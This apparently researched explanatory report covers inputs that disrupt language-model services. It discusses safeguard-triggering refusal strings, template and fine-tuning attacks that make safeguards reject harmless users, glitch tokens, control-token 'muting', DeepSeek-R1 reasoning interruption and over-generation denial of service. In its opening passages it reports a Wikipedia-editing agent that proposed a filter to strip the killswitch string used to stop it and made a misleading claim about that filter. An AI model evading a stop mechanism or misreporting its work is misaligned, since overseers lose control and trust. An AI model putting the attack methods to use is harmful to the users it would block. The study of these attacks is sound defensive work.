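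Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that the killswitch didn't work. *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), a post of 12 March, likewise claims that the string has no effect on the agent's responses, and omits the failures described three days earlier. Both statements fit the second attempt, after the operator's repair, so they need not contradict the earlier reports of failure. *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026), in Wikipedia's own newspaper, confirms that editors blocked the account but refers readers to The Wikipedian for the story.

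Under the name clawtom (2026), the agent proposed in *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook* that NanoClaw, the open-source program on which it ran, add a filter for fetched web pages. It also claimed that this filter had caught the string on Wikipedia, which is wrong, or at least misleading. A reviewer found that the filter, as submitted, had no effect because it returned the cleaned text under the wrong field name, so the model would have received the original page. The second attempt more likely failed because of the operator's separate repair.

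The first attempt therefore probably did stop the agent, but the agent's post is the only source for the twelve-hour search. The operator, Bryan Jacobs, confirmed his role to 404 Media and objected to the use of the killswitch. According to Gizmodo, he also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience on Wikipedia.

The editors tried the string because a block stops an account from editing articles but doesn't shut down the program behind it, which can go on posting to the account's talk page. The string stopped the program itself, including any work it was doing for its owner outside Wikipedia. An operator who knew about the string could filter it out, and this one apparently found it and did so within a few days.

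### A flaw in Claude or in the products built on it?

Frichette argues that the string was an "integration risk" rather than a vulnerability in Claude, and that the risk arises when developers put untrusted text into the context without safeguards. He advises developers to remove the string from everything the model will read, check for the stop reason `refusal`, and have another way to finish the task, such as passing it to a person.

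Critics blamed the design of the trigger. morattisec objected that a single string could cause trouble even when a model only read it as data. In *Blocking Claude*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, a commenter suggested that Anthropic could make the string work in prompts but not in tool results. That would have protected Aphyr's readers and the Wikipedia agent, but not a product that copies a stranger's form entry into the prompt, where the string would still work.

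The critics have the better case for this particular string. When the Claude app stopped at Aphyr's blog, poor integration by an outside developer wasn't the cause, because Anthropic had made the model, the app and the tool that fetched the page. Frichette himself notes that the string also affected Claude Code, another Anthropic product. Anthropic could have let developers request a test refusal through a setting in the API request, separate from the text. Developers could then have run the same test, and no web page or support ticket could have triggered the refusal.

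Frichette's advice applies even when the test string is absent, because a classifier can also stop a response over text that resembles a dangerous request. A product that can't handle a refusal will fail in that case too.

### The patch

One of Aphyr's commenters predicted that Anthropic would notice what people were doing and remove the string from its documentation within about two days, but the fix took longer. Frichette now warns on his page that, as of May 2026, Anthropic has patched the behaviour and the string no longer triggers a refusal. He keeps the page for historical interest and doesn't explain how the patch works.

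Anthropic's documentation is consistent with this. Its page on streaming refusals included the test string in September 2025, but by autumn 2026 Anthropic had removed the string without replacing it. The page doesn't mention the patch, so Frichette's warning remains the direct evidence for it.

For real refusals, the newer page recommends falling back to another Claude model, because resending the same request to the same model will usually bring another refusal.

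An agent can still stop without an obvious error. In Managed Agents, a newer Anthropic product, a refused turn leaves the session idle, and the main stop reason can be `end_turn`, the value for a normal finish. Developers are supposed to check a second field for the refusal, but Anthropic warns that this field can be empty even when a classifier has stopped the turn.

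## Can a safety classifier be made to block harmless requests?

The refusal test string stopped Claude because Anthropic had built its classifier to react to it. A classifier can also flag harmless text by mistake, which is called a false positive. An attacker can provoke false positives on purpose, and a company can cause many of them itself by setting its classifier to be cautious, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

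### The threshold and its cost

A safety classifier typically stops a response when the text's danger score is above a threshold set by the provider. A chemistry student's question and a poisoner's can look alike and get similar scores, so lowering the threshold to stop more poisoners also stops more students. To let fewer poisoners through and also block fewer students, the provider needs a classifier that is better at telling them apart.

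Dangerous requests are rare, so most flags can be wrong even when the classifier is good. Suppose one message in 10,000 is dangerous, and the classifier catches 99% of dangerous messages but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million messages, it will stop 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

The longer a session runs, the more likely the classifier is to block a harmless message. If it wrongly flags 1% of messages and its errors are independent, about 18% of sessions with 20 harmless messages will be interrupted at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰).

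In practice, errors are correlated. Because of context replay, the passage that set off the classifier is usually still in the conversation when the user sends the next message. Errors also depend on the subject, so a virologist will see far more of them than a novelist. A product with a low average error rate can therefore barely work for some users. Suppose that 5% of users work on something close to a forbidden topic, and that the classifier wrongly flags 20% of their messages and nobody else's. The average is still 1% of messages, and the classifier now interrupts only about 4.9% of all 20-message sessions, but it interrupts almost 99% of the sessions of those 5% of users.

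### Making a safeguard reject its own user

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether an attacker could deliberately cause false positives. They first released the study in October 2024, and every safeguard in it dates from 2024 or earlier.

In the main scenario, the attacker wants to stop a particular user from using an assistant and has no access to the provider's server. The user's own program stores prompt templates, which are fixed text that it adds to whatever the user types. The attacker adds a few words to a template. The safeguard reads the whole request, so it may reject a maths question because of words the user never saw. Let *f* be the safeguard, which returns 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe". With the original template *t*, *f*(*u* + *t*) = 0 for a harmless prompt *u*. The attacker looks for an altered template *t*′ that makes *f*(*u*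 + *t*′) = 1 for as many harmless prompts as possible.

The attacker could change the template by exploiting a flaw in the victim's software or by publishing a template that the victim adopts. Someone who can already write files on the victim's computer could break the program instead, but Zhang and colleagues argue that their attack is stealthier. A user who got repeated refusals might well blame the provider's safety policy.

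An automated search finds the added words. It starts with text that the safeguard already rejects and changes it step by step, keeping versions that are shorter and look more innocent but are still rejected. The search works best if the attacker has a copy of the safeguard, which is possible with Llama Guard, a family of safety classifiers that Meta has released publicly. Without a copy, the attacker has to work from the replies alone.

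The study tested three versions of Llama Guard and three chat models trained to refuse dangerous requests. Rejecting a harmless prompt is a system-level failure when Llama Guard does it and a model-level failure when a chat model does. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each safeguard rejected. The prompts covered general questions, programming, maths and logic, and the researchers tested on different prompts from those they used in the search.

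| Safeguard | Attacker has a copy, words at the end | Attacker has a copy, words at a random place | Attacker sees only replies, words at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | 53.5% | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | 79.6% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 83.5% | 85.1% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 99.9% | 94.3% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | – | – | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 15.5% |

Adding about 30 characters of ordinary English words made Llama Guard 3 block 97% of prompts. Short questions were easier to block than long ones. The newest Llama Guard was more vulnerable than the first, especially when the words could appear anywhere in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that its developers had paid little attention to false positives.

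The attack was much weaker against GPT-4o, the most capable model in the table. Words that Zhang and colleagues had prepared against Llama Guard 3 made Llama Guard 2 block 65.8% of prompts, but made GPT-4o block only 0.7%. They suggest that GPT-4o's reasoning protects it. This is doubtful, since they didn't test the idea and GPT-4o has no separate reasoning step before it answers.

The other method corrupts the model itself through fine-tuning, extra training on a small set of examples. An insider or a supplier of the examples includes harmless questions paired with refusals. After ten such examples, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of harmless prompts and GPT-4o refused 2.3%. In a variant with 20 examples, the model learned to refuse only when a particular innocent-looking sentence was present, and the attacker put that sentence in the victim's template. The refusal rates rose to 77.8% for GPT-3.5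 and 12.5% for GPT-4o.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two existing defences against the altered templates. One changes parts of the input at random to disrupt wording that works only in an exact form, and the other adds protective text. These could bring the attack's success rate down to around 40%, but the safeguard then caught fewer than 30% of dangerous requests and wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless ones when no attack was under way. If each harmless message had an independent 10% chance of being flagged, about 88% of 20-message sessions would have at least one message blocked. Checking the template is a better remedy, because the added words are in a file on the user's side and someone who finds them can delete them.

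Later work describes or extends the attack but does not repeat it on newer safeguards. Xu and Parhi summarise it in their survey. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) applies the idea to systems that look up documents before they answer. The attacker plants a document containing a request that the model will refuse, so that the model also refuses the user's unrelated question. A model may ignore the planted request and answer from the other documents, so the attacker also has to add text that draws attention to the request. The percentages in the table are therefore evidence about safeguards from 2024, and the classifiers that Anthropic or OpenAI runs in 2026 could do better or worse.

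Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that planted text can also overload a guardrail, keeping it reasoning for so long that the agent waiting for its verdict can't continue.

### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. It came with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It also said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

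Complaints began within hours. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model the day after launch, though the same question got a normal answer a day later. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* reproduces a forum post from a user doing software security research. According to the notice this user received in Claude Code, flags sometimes occur in "safe, normal conversations".

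Such reports can be true alongside Anthropic's figure, although IlSoftware.it presents them as contradicting it. An immunologist may hit a block in nearly every session while the average stays below 5%. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that another safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Users couldn't see this safeguard until Anthropic gave way to criticism the next day. It targeted people developing AI models, so some of its flags would have been correct, but the estimate shows how unevenly a classifier can affect users.

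The 5% figure is also weaker evidence about false positives than it seems, because it counts correct and mistaken flags together and comes from early data, before the public had used the model much.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block even requests that it knows are probably benign, so that fewer disguised dangerous ones get through. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and says the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the margin covered almost all biology queries at launch, and argues that a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

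The trade-off soon appeared in cybersecurity too. On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew the model for almost three weeks. Anthropic restored it on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but warned that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

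In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, which reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Fable 5 could then help more people interpret lab results or understand symptoms, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

In September, Anthropic promised in *Made with Fable 5.1* that Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. The announcement also described this as 60% fewer false positives, but the two aren't quite the same, because Anthropic had also started to allow the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Some of the drop therefore came from permitting requests that were previously off limits, and only the rest came from a classifier that made fewer mistakes.

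### What fallback does after a block

Anthropic's main remedy for the remaining errors is fallback to another model. It is on by default in the Claude app, where the user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. Developers who use the API have to request fallback, and Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that they must do so in every call. A product can handle the first message correctly and still return a bare refusal when the user presses a retry button, because the code behind the button builds its own request, which may not ask for fallback.

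Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* specifies that only a stop by a safety classifier triggers a switch to a fallback model. If the requested model is overloaded or the customer has reached a rate limit, the API returns that error unchanged. The API also doesn't switch models when the model itself refuses.

After a switch between models, the response includes the name of the model that answered, a list of every attempt with its token counts, and a marker at each handover with the names of both models and the category of the refusal. The final stop reason is normally `end_turn`, so a developer who checks only that field won't notice the refusal. If a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the second model continues from the text already on the screen.

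The category also affects the price. The table gives the position in autumn 2026.

| Category | What it covers | Does Anthropic charge for a refusal before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Help with malware or exploits | No |
| `bio` | Help with biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Requests to write out the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
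| `general_harms` | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

At launch, as Bricken and colleagues explain, a refusal before any output was free in every category. Anthropic then began charging for these refusals in some categories to discourage large-scale probing of its safeguards. It chose categories in which it measures few false positives, though it doesn't publish the rates. A scientist who sends 100,000 tokens of research papers to Fable 5 at the full price of $10 per million tokens and gets a mistaken `bio` refusal pays $1 for no answer. An answer from the fallback model costs extra. In every category, if a refusal comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and any text already received. Anthropic gives a credit so that the customer doesn't pay twice to store the conversation for reuse.

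Some requests still end in a refusal:

- The developer hasn't switched fallback on, or a user of the app has switched it off, in which case the chat pauses until the user edits the message or picks another model.
- The category has no recommended substitute. This is the case for `reasoning_extraction`, where Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt.
- The substitute is overloaded or has reached its rate limit. The API then returns the original refusal and may suggest a model to try directly.
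- The substitute refuses too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* notes that Opus 4.8 has safeguards of its own.

The second case can reproduce the template attack by accident. Developers often ask a model to fill in a "reasoning" section before its answer, and Anthropic lists such sections among the common causes of a `reasoning_extraction` refusal. If the instruction is in the system prompt, it accompanies every message, so the product could refuse many users because of a line its developer wrote in good faith.

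### How much weaker is the second answer?

Users lose little on simple questions, such as what a protein is, because Opus 4.8 can answer them. The loss is greater on harder work, and Anthropic's test results give some idea of how much greater.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1 with its normal safeguards. When the safeguards intervened in a cybersecurity task, Opus 4.8 completed it. The gap of about five points is the closest thing to a measure of how much the safeguards lower performance when fallback is working, although some of it may be due to chance and Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks were affected.

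Biology requests that fall back go to Opus 5, which scored 29.0% on a test of scientific research tasks, against 52.6% for Fable 5.1. The researcher then gets a considerably weaker model. The loss may have been slight with the original Fable 5, which scored only 24.7% on the same test, although its own safeguards may have lowered that score.

Fallback didn't prevent every failure. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where its safeguards intervened.

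Fallback also changes what an attacker can achieve. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that the classifiers read everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory. This partly confirms early users' suspicion that the system looked beyond their latest message. An outsider might therefore provoke a false positive with a shared document, without altering anyone's templates. With fallback on, the victim would usually get an answer from Opus, and the app would stay on that model until the user switched back. To stop the assistant from answering at all, the attacker would need text that the second model also refuses, or a victim whose product has no fallback.

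## Can an input leave the model itself unable to answer?

Some inputs trigger a safety classifier, which stops a model that might have answered well. Other inputs cause the model itself to repeat text, produce gibberish or stop before it reaches the answer. These include a question about an emoji that doesn't exist, strings that barely appeared in the model's training data, and text that interferes with control tokens.

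### The seahorse emoji

Unicode, the international standard for characters and emoji, doesn't include a seahorse, but in September 2025 ChatGPT and several other assistants said it did. When a user asked to see the emoji, ChatGPT might print a tropical fish, retract it, print a horse, retract that too, and continue this way for several paragraphs. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025), an informal test of how other models handled the question, traces the question's popularity to a post on X on 6 September. In November the news site Futurism was still writing about ChatGPT's "stammering".

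An early round of the benchmark used 235,905 tokens over 360 calls, or about 655 per call. That is a lot for a question with a one-word answer, although the total may include the questions and hidden reasoning. In one transcript, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, gets stuck in the same loop.

The best-known explanation comes from Theia Vogel, a programmer who studies how language models work internally, and depends on the last step of generation. After processing the context, the model has a list of numbers, *h*, that represents what should come next. It also has a similar list, *wᵢ*, for each token *i* in its vocabulary. The model multiplies the two lists to get a score, *zᵢ* = *wᵢ* · *h*, and a token with a higher score is more likely to come next.

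The blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an account of what happens next, crediting it to Brian Huang. To write an emoji, the model builds an *h* that roughly combines the animal with the idea of an emoji. For a fish, this *h* is close to the entry for a real emoji, which gets the highest score. A seahorse has no such entry, so the highest score goes to something nearby, such as a horse or fish emoji. Many emoji take several tokens, but the argument is the same. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) also treats the problem as a gap in the vocabulary.

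The model has no access to the chosen emoji until the software adds it to the context. Once the context contains "here it is" followed by a horse, the model is likely to continue with a correction. The next attempt starts from much the same *h* and produces another near match. The loop ends when the model writes that the emoji doesn't exist, otherwise gives up, or reaches the length limit.

Vogel's evidence for the combined representation comes from the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final scoring step to its earlier layers. This shows roughly what the model would write if it stopped at a given layer. In Meta's open model Llama 3.3, the results for the intermediate layers included "sea", "horse" and the start of an emoji. This is fairly good evidence for Llama. Outsiders can't run the test on GPT-5 or Claude, so the claim that they fail for the same reason is an inference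 from their similar replies.

The reason the models answer yes in the first place is uncertain. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two suggestions from Vogel. Many people wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, so the training data may contain their mistake. Or the models may generalise from the many other sea creatures in Unicode. Someone formally proposed a seahorse emoji, but the proposal was rejected in 2018.

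Futurism blamed ChatGPT's tendency to bend the truth to satisfy the user. That might help explain the initial yes, but it explains the loop poorly, because a model that only had to satisfy the user could print a horse emoji and stop.

These tests and reports concern models from 2025. Later models have probably been trained on text about the missing emoji, which could teach them to answer no. That would prevent this loop without changing the scoring step, so a question about another symbol that people wrongly think exists could still cause one.

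### Glitch tokens

Unlike the missing entry that the model needs for the seahorse, a glitch token is in the vocabulary, but the model can't use it properly.

Developers fix the vocabulary of tokens before they train the model. In the usual method, byte pair encoding, a program starts with the single bytes in a large sample of text and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often. A string that is common in the sample, however odd, can therefore get its own token. The developers then train the model, often on different or more carefully filtered text. If the string hardly appears in that text, training barely adjusts the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The embedding then stays close to its random starting values and carries almost no meaning.

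Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins brought the problem to wide attention in early 2023. They found a group of strange tokens in OpenAI's older models and asked GPT-3 to repeat them. It responded with unrelated words, evasions or insults. The most famous of these tokens, SolidGoldMagikarp, was the username of someone in a Reddit forum where people counted upwards together. The model probably failed on it because the forum was in the text used to build the vocabulary but mostly absent from the text used for training.

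A single space can determine whether a glitch token appears. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about the games studio Nitrome. When the name stood on its own, the tokeniser split it into "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered correctly. When the question contained "TheNitrome", with no space, the tokeniser treated it as a single token, and the model wrote about curry.

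Li and colleagues tested every token in three vocabularies, 182,517 in all, on seven models. Each model had to repeat the token, spell it with hyphens and give its length. For each task, *Per*(*t*) is 1 if the model handles token *t* correctly and 0 otherwise. The glitch score is *C*(*t*) = −Σ*Per*(*t*), and a token counts as a glitch if *C*(*t*) ≥ −2, meaning the model failed at least one of the three tasks. They found 7,895 such tokens and sorted the failures into five types. The table gives each type's share on the repetition task for five of the models.

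| Model | Random characters | Repeats or queries the question | Spelling mistake | Unrelated text | Declines the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 53.2% | 24.4% | 12.8% | 9.7% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.2% | 16.2% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 72.4% | 23.9% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.6% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.4% | 27.8% | 10.5% | 14.3% | 0% |

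Most of these failures leave the user with a wrong answer, and only GPT-4 ever declined the task. Some of its refusals may have been unrelated to glitches, since the study's example is an offensive word that GPT-4 wouldn't repeat. On the spelling task, four of the five models in the table mostly made spelling mistakes, while GPT-4 mostly produced random characters. Glitch tokens also led to longer replies, averaging 199 tokens compared with 59 for normal tokens. This affects the cost of running a model more than it affects any one user's chat.

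The figure of 7,895 overstates how many tokens the models had barely learned. A model fails the test if it miscounts a token's letters, which language models often do with ordinary words. The reported glitch tokens include the German word "wurden" and "(String", a common fragment of program code. In two large collections of real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-4's glitch tokens made up about 2.5% of all tokens, so a 100-token message would contain two or three of them on average. ChatGPT would have been nearly unusable if each one had derailed the model.

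The overlap between models also suggests that rare tokens are only part of the explanation. The 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 have the same vocabulary and training data, so if rarity explained everything, they should have trouble with nearly the same tokens. They shared only 1,070, about a third. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also have a common vocabulary, shared 1,827, about 65%.

Developers can look for these tokens before release. Testing a whole vocabulary took Li and colleagues more than a week, so they built a faster tool, GlitchHunter. Because glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings, the tool searches near each one it finds. This reduced the number of queries by 73% and the time by 80%. Precision was as high as 99%, but the tool found only 63% of the glitch tokens on average. A later tool, GlitchMiner, searches for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what to write next.

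A developer who finds a bad token can drop it from the next vocabulary or train the model on more text that contains it. Neither step prevents new bad tokens. The vocabulary that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share has no single token for SolidGoldMagikarp, but it does have one for davidjl, another Reddit user name. GPT-3.5 wrote "justice" when asked to repeat davidjl. The problem can return whenever a company builds a vocabulary from text that differs from the model's training data, but the measurements here only cover models from 2024 and earlier.

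### Control tokens in ordinary text

The model learns the meaning of control tokens in training. These tokens cause trouble when the same characters appear in ordinary text, because the software has to distinguish commands from text the user wrote.

Suppose a student pastes a programming tutorial into a chatbot and asks for a summary. Halfway down, the tutorial quotes the marker that ends a text, a few characters between angle brackets. If the tokeniser turns these characters into the real control token, that token signals to the model that the document is over and whatever follows is unrelated. The model might then summarise only the first half, ignore the question or write nothing.

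The software can also reject the text. By default, OpenAI's open-source tokeniser, tiktoken, raises an error when it finds characters that match a control token, and the developer has to choose how to treat them. If the developer hasn't written code to handle this error, the student may get a failure notice for a harmless question. This is a system-level failure, since the model never receives the request. Malformed input can cause similar errors elsewhere in the software.

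Ideally for the student, the tokeniser splits the marker into ordinary pieces, such as a bracket, a bar and a few words, so the model can read the whole tutorial and explain what the marker does.

This protects the input but not necessarily the output. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues showed this in their 2023 study of indirect injection, with an attack called "muting". A web page instructs the assistant to begin its reply with the end-of-text marker. If the model produces the real control token, generation stops and the user gets an empty reply. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists muting as an attack on availability.

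Muting is hard to rule out completely because the software can't forbid the end token, which every normal answer needs in order to finish. A provider could block it as the first token, but an instruction to write one word first would get around that. The attack works only if the model follows a planted instruction and produces the control token itself, not the separate characters that spell it. The 2023 work is a proof of concept, so it is weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed against assistants in 2026.

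The same model can also respond to different markers in different products. Cui and Zuo (2025), in *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested this with DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 writes its reasoning, then a marker (a control token) that ends the reasoning, and then the answer. One form of this marker worked on DeepSeek's own website and API. Tencent's Yuanbao app and the Volcano Engine platform also offered R1, and that form did not work there, but another form did.

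### Reasoning interruption in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's API returns R1's reasoning and its answer in separate fields. In March 2025, Cui, Hooi and colleagues discovered by accident that the answer field could come back empty. They were testing whether a model would accept a wrong number from its own earlier reasoning (*Process or Result?*, 2025). They took R1's reasoning on a maths problem, changed a digit in the result and gave the altered reasoning back to R1 with the problem. On three of six word problems, R1 worked through the task and then returned no answer.

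R1 was also very likely to return an empty answer when the researchers gave back its reasoning unaltered, so the changed digit wasn't the cause. They also tried the tampered reasoning on OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao, but reported empty answers only for R1.

They thought that plain arithmetic would rarely have this effect. An April follow-up, *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* (Cui, Cai and Wang, 2025), found the opposite. The researchers generated random arithmetic problems, collected R1's reasoning on each, and fed that reasoning back to R1 to see whether the answer disappeared. They needed 125 attempts to collect 100 working prompts, 25 for each of the four basic operations.

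The researchers then had another model, DeepSeek-V3, shorten the prompts to about 60% of their length, and ran each prompt three times. The shortened subtraction prompts produced an empty answer in 65% of 75 trials. Shortening made the multiplication and division prompts much less effective, and they couldn't explain the difference.

The attack is meant for an assistant that receives a normal question together with planted text. In most of these trials, the researchers left out the question because they assumed it would make almost no difference next to thousands of tokens of old reasoning. Cui and Zuo tested this assumption with a 723-token prompt that worked reliably on its own, and it stopped working when they put a legitimate question in front of it. The success rates from April are therefore better evidence of a fault in R1 than of what an attacker could have done to a real product.

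#### How the explanation changed

The April paper suggested that the planted reasoning made R1 produce its end-of-reasoning token too early. R1 would then have written its answer straight away, and the software would have filed this answer as reasoning, leaving the answer field empty.

In May, Cui and Zuo argued that the token was missing, not early. They used three tests:

- They made R1 produce the token early on purpose. The reasoning broke off, and the rest of it spilled into the answer field. In the empty replies, by contrast, the reasoning was complete.
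- They set a very low limit on the length of the answer. This hardly changed the length of the reasoning, as it should have done if the reasoning field had really contained the answer.
- They took the reasoning from a failed reply and asked R1 to continue it. R1 added nothing. When they put the missing token at the end, R1 continued with a normal answer.

The last test is the most convincing, because adding one token restored the answer. The length test is weaker, since Cui and Zuo also found that DeepSeek's own service often exceeded the limits they set. Together, the tests are good evidence that R1 finished its reasoning and then stopped without marking the transition to the answer. They don't show why old reasoning in the prompt had this effect.

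Under the definitions used here, this is a model-level failure because the model omitted the token, although Cui and Zuo call it a system-level fault. The software split the text correctly and found no answer. The reasoning might contain the right solution, but an app that shows only the answer field would hide it from the user.

The April paper reports that a simple remedy, setting the first character of R1's output to a space, generally restored normal answers. It also cites work by Marjanović and colleagues, who found that R1 sometimes became incoherent on very long texts and stopped before finishing its reasoning. A user could therefore run into a similar problem without any attack.

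#### Reasoning that overflows into the answer

Cui and Zuo also used the early token as a separate attack. Their planted text was only 109 tokens long, compared with more than 2,000 for the older method. It made R1 end its official reasoning almost immediately and then continue reasoning in the answer field. If this continued long enough, it used up the space for the answer, and the user received pages of unfinished reasoning.

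The researchers tested 50 questions from each of three collections, on DeepSeek's service and on Volcano Engine. Under the conditions most favourable to the attack, R1 failed to give the correct answer 96% of the time on average. The attack worked better when the developer had set a low limit on answer length. The end-of-reasoning marker often appeared later on a line by itself, so software could look for it as a sign of the attack. The researchers also suggested telling the model to ignore such markers, but this defence is less dependable because the model may not follow the instruction.

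#### Are later models affected?

The experiments on empty answers are from spring 2025 and revealed the fault only in DeepSeek-R1. They don't show whether DeepSeek's later models have it. Newer research shows that the end-of-reasoning token can also be unreliable in other models, where it causes a different problem.

*‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies a common way to save computing power, in which software monitors the model's reasoning and inserts the end-of-reasoning token as soon as the answer seems settled. The model should then answer, but it often kept reasoning in the answer field and later produced a second end-of-reasoning token.

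How often this happened depended heavily on the model. Averaged across five sets of maths and science questions, the rates with two methods of choosing when to stop were 34% and 23% for QwQ-32B, and 16% and 28% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They were below 3% for Qwen3-14B and a smaller distilled model. Size alone can't explain the difference, because two of these models have 14 billion parameters and very different rates.

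In the detailed test, on the larger distilled model, the second token never appeared when the model had ended its reasoning by itself. It appeared more often the more reasoning the software had cut off, reaching about 40% when at least nine tenths was missing. This fits Cui and Zuo's last test, in which R1 had already finished its reasoning and had only an answer left to write, and the inserted token worked well.

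Koh and colleagues suspected that the models gave the inserted token too little weight. They added a constant to its attention score, which determines how much it influences the next token. On 99 maths problems where the larger distilled model had kept reasoning, this reduced the share with a second token from 100% to 19% and cut the typical answer from 1,678 tokens to 777. But accuracy on these problems fell from 92% to 80%, so the model had needed the extra reasoning in some cases.

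All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and most eventually answered. The study is evidence that a control token can fail to change what a model does, but it doesn't test for the empty answers that R1 gave.

### Why the same input can fail once and work the next time

For the April experiments, the researchers selected the 100 original arithmetic prompts because each had already caused R1 to return an empty answer once. When they ran these prompts again, R1 gave an answer in many of the trials.

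The variation comes mainly from how software chooses each token. It turns the scores into probabilities with the formula *pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature setting, and then usually draws a token at random. If R1 has an 80% chance of ending its output without the marker, about one run in five will include the marker and produce an answer. Each token also becomes part of the context for the next, so a small difference early on can lead to a completely different reply, which is why one seahorse chat may end after a single wrong fish while another fills the screen.

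At a low temperature, the model almost always picks the most probable token. Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero and still ran each test five times to limit the effect of any remaining variation. Output can still vary because busy servers can carry out the same calculation in a slightly different order, and the rounding differences are sometimes enough to change which token is picked when two are almost equally probable.

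The shortened subtraction prompts failed 65% of the time on average. If runs are independent, a prompt with that failure rate will fail three times in a row only about 27% of the time (0.65³).

A string filter always returns the same result for the same text, so a filter on the user's message will block that message every time until someone changes the rule or the message. The "David Mayer" filter apparently checked ChatGPT's output instead, so whether it blocked a reply could depend on the reply's wording.

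## Can one request use enough computing to slow the service for others?

In laboratory tests, one very long answer barely delays the other users of a modern server, but several dozen or a few hundred can bring a small server close to a standstill, mainly by filling its memory. Output or hidden reasoning far longer than the task needs is called over-generation. It can happen without an attacker, as when a chatbot gets stuck correcting its own emoji, but researchers have also designed inputs that cause it on purpose. Over-generation keeps the person who sent the request waiting, and it uses a machine that other people's requests may be running on.

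### Why long answers are expensive

A server handles a request in two stages, which *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as the basis of these attacks. In the first, prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in one pass. In the second, decoding, it makes another pass for every token it writes. A 20-token question with a 16,000-token answer therefore takes one pass to read and about 16,000 to answer.

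Long answers also take up memory. To avoid repeating work, the server stores some intermediate results for every token in the context. This store is called the key-value cache, or KV cache, and the server normally keeps it until the answer ends. For a standard model, its size in bytes is

*S* = 2 × *L* × *layers* × *heads* × *d* × *b*

where *L* is the number of tokens so far, *heads* is the number of key-value heads in each layer, *d* is the number of values each head stores, and *b* is the number of bytes per value. The 2 is there because the model stores both a "key" and a "value". Suppose a small model has 32 layers and 8 heads, with *d* = 128 and *b* = 2. Each token then takes up about 131 kilobytes. A 500-token answer needs about 66 megabytes, and a 16,384-token answer needs about 2.1 gigabytes.

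Amplification is the length of the answer under attack divided by the normal length. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) raised the length from 489 tokens to 16,384 for GPT-4o, an amplification of 33.5, and from 584 tokens to 16,384 for the smaller GPT-4o mini, an amplification of 28.

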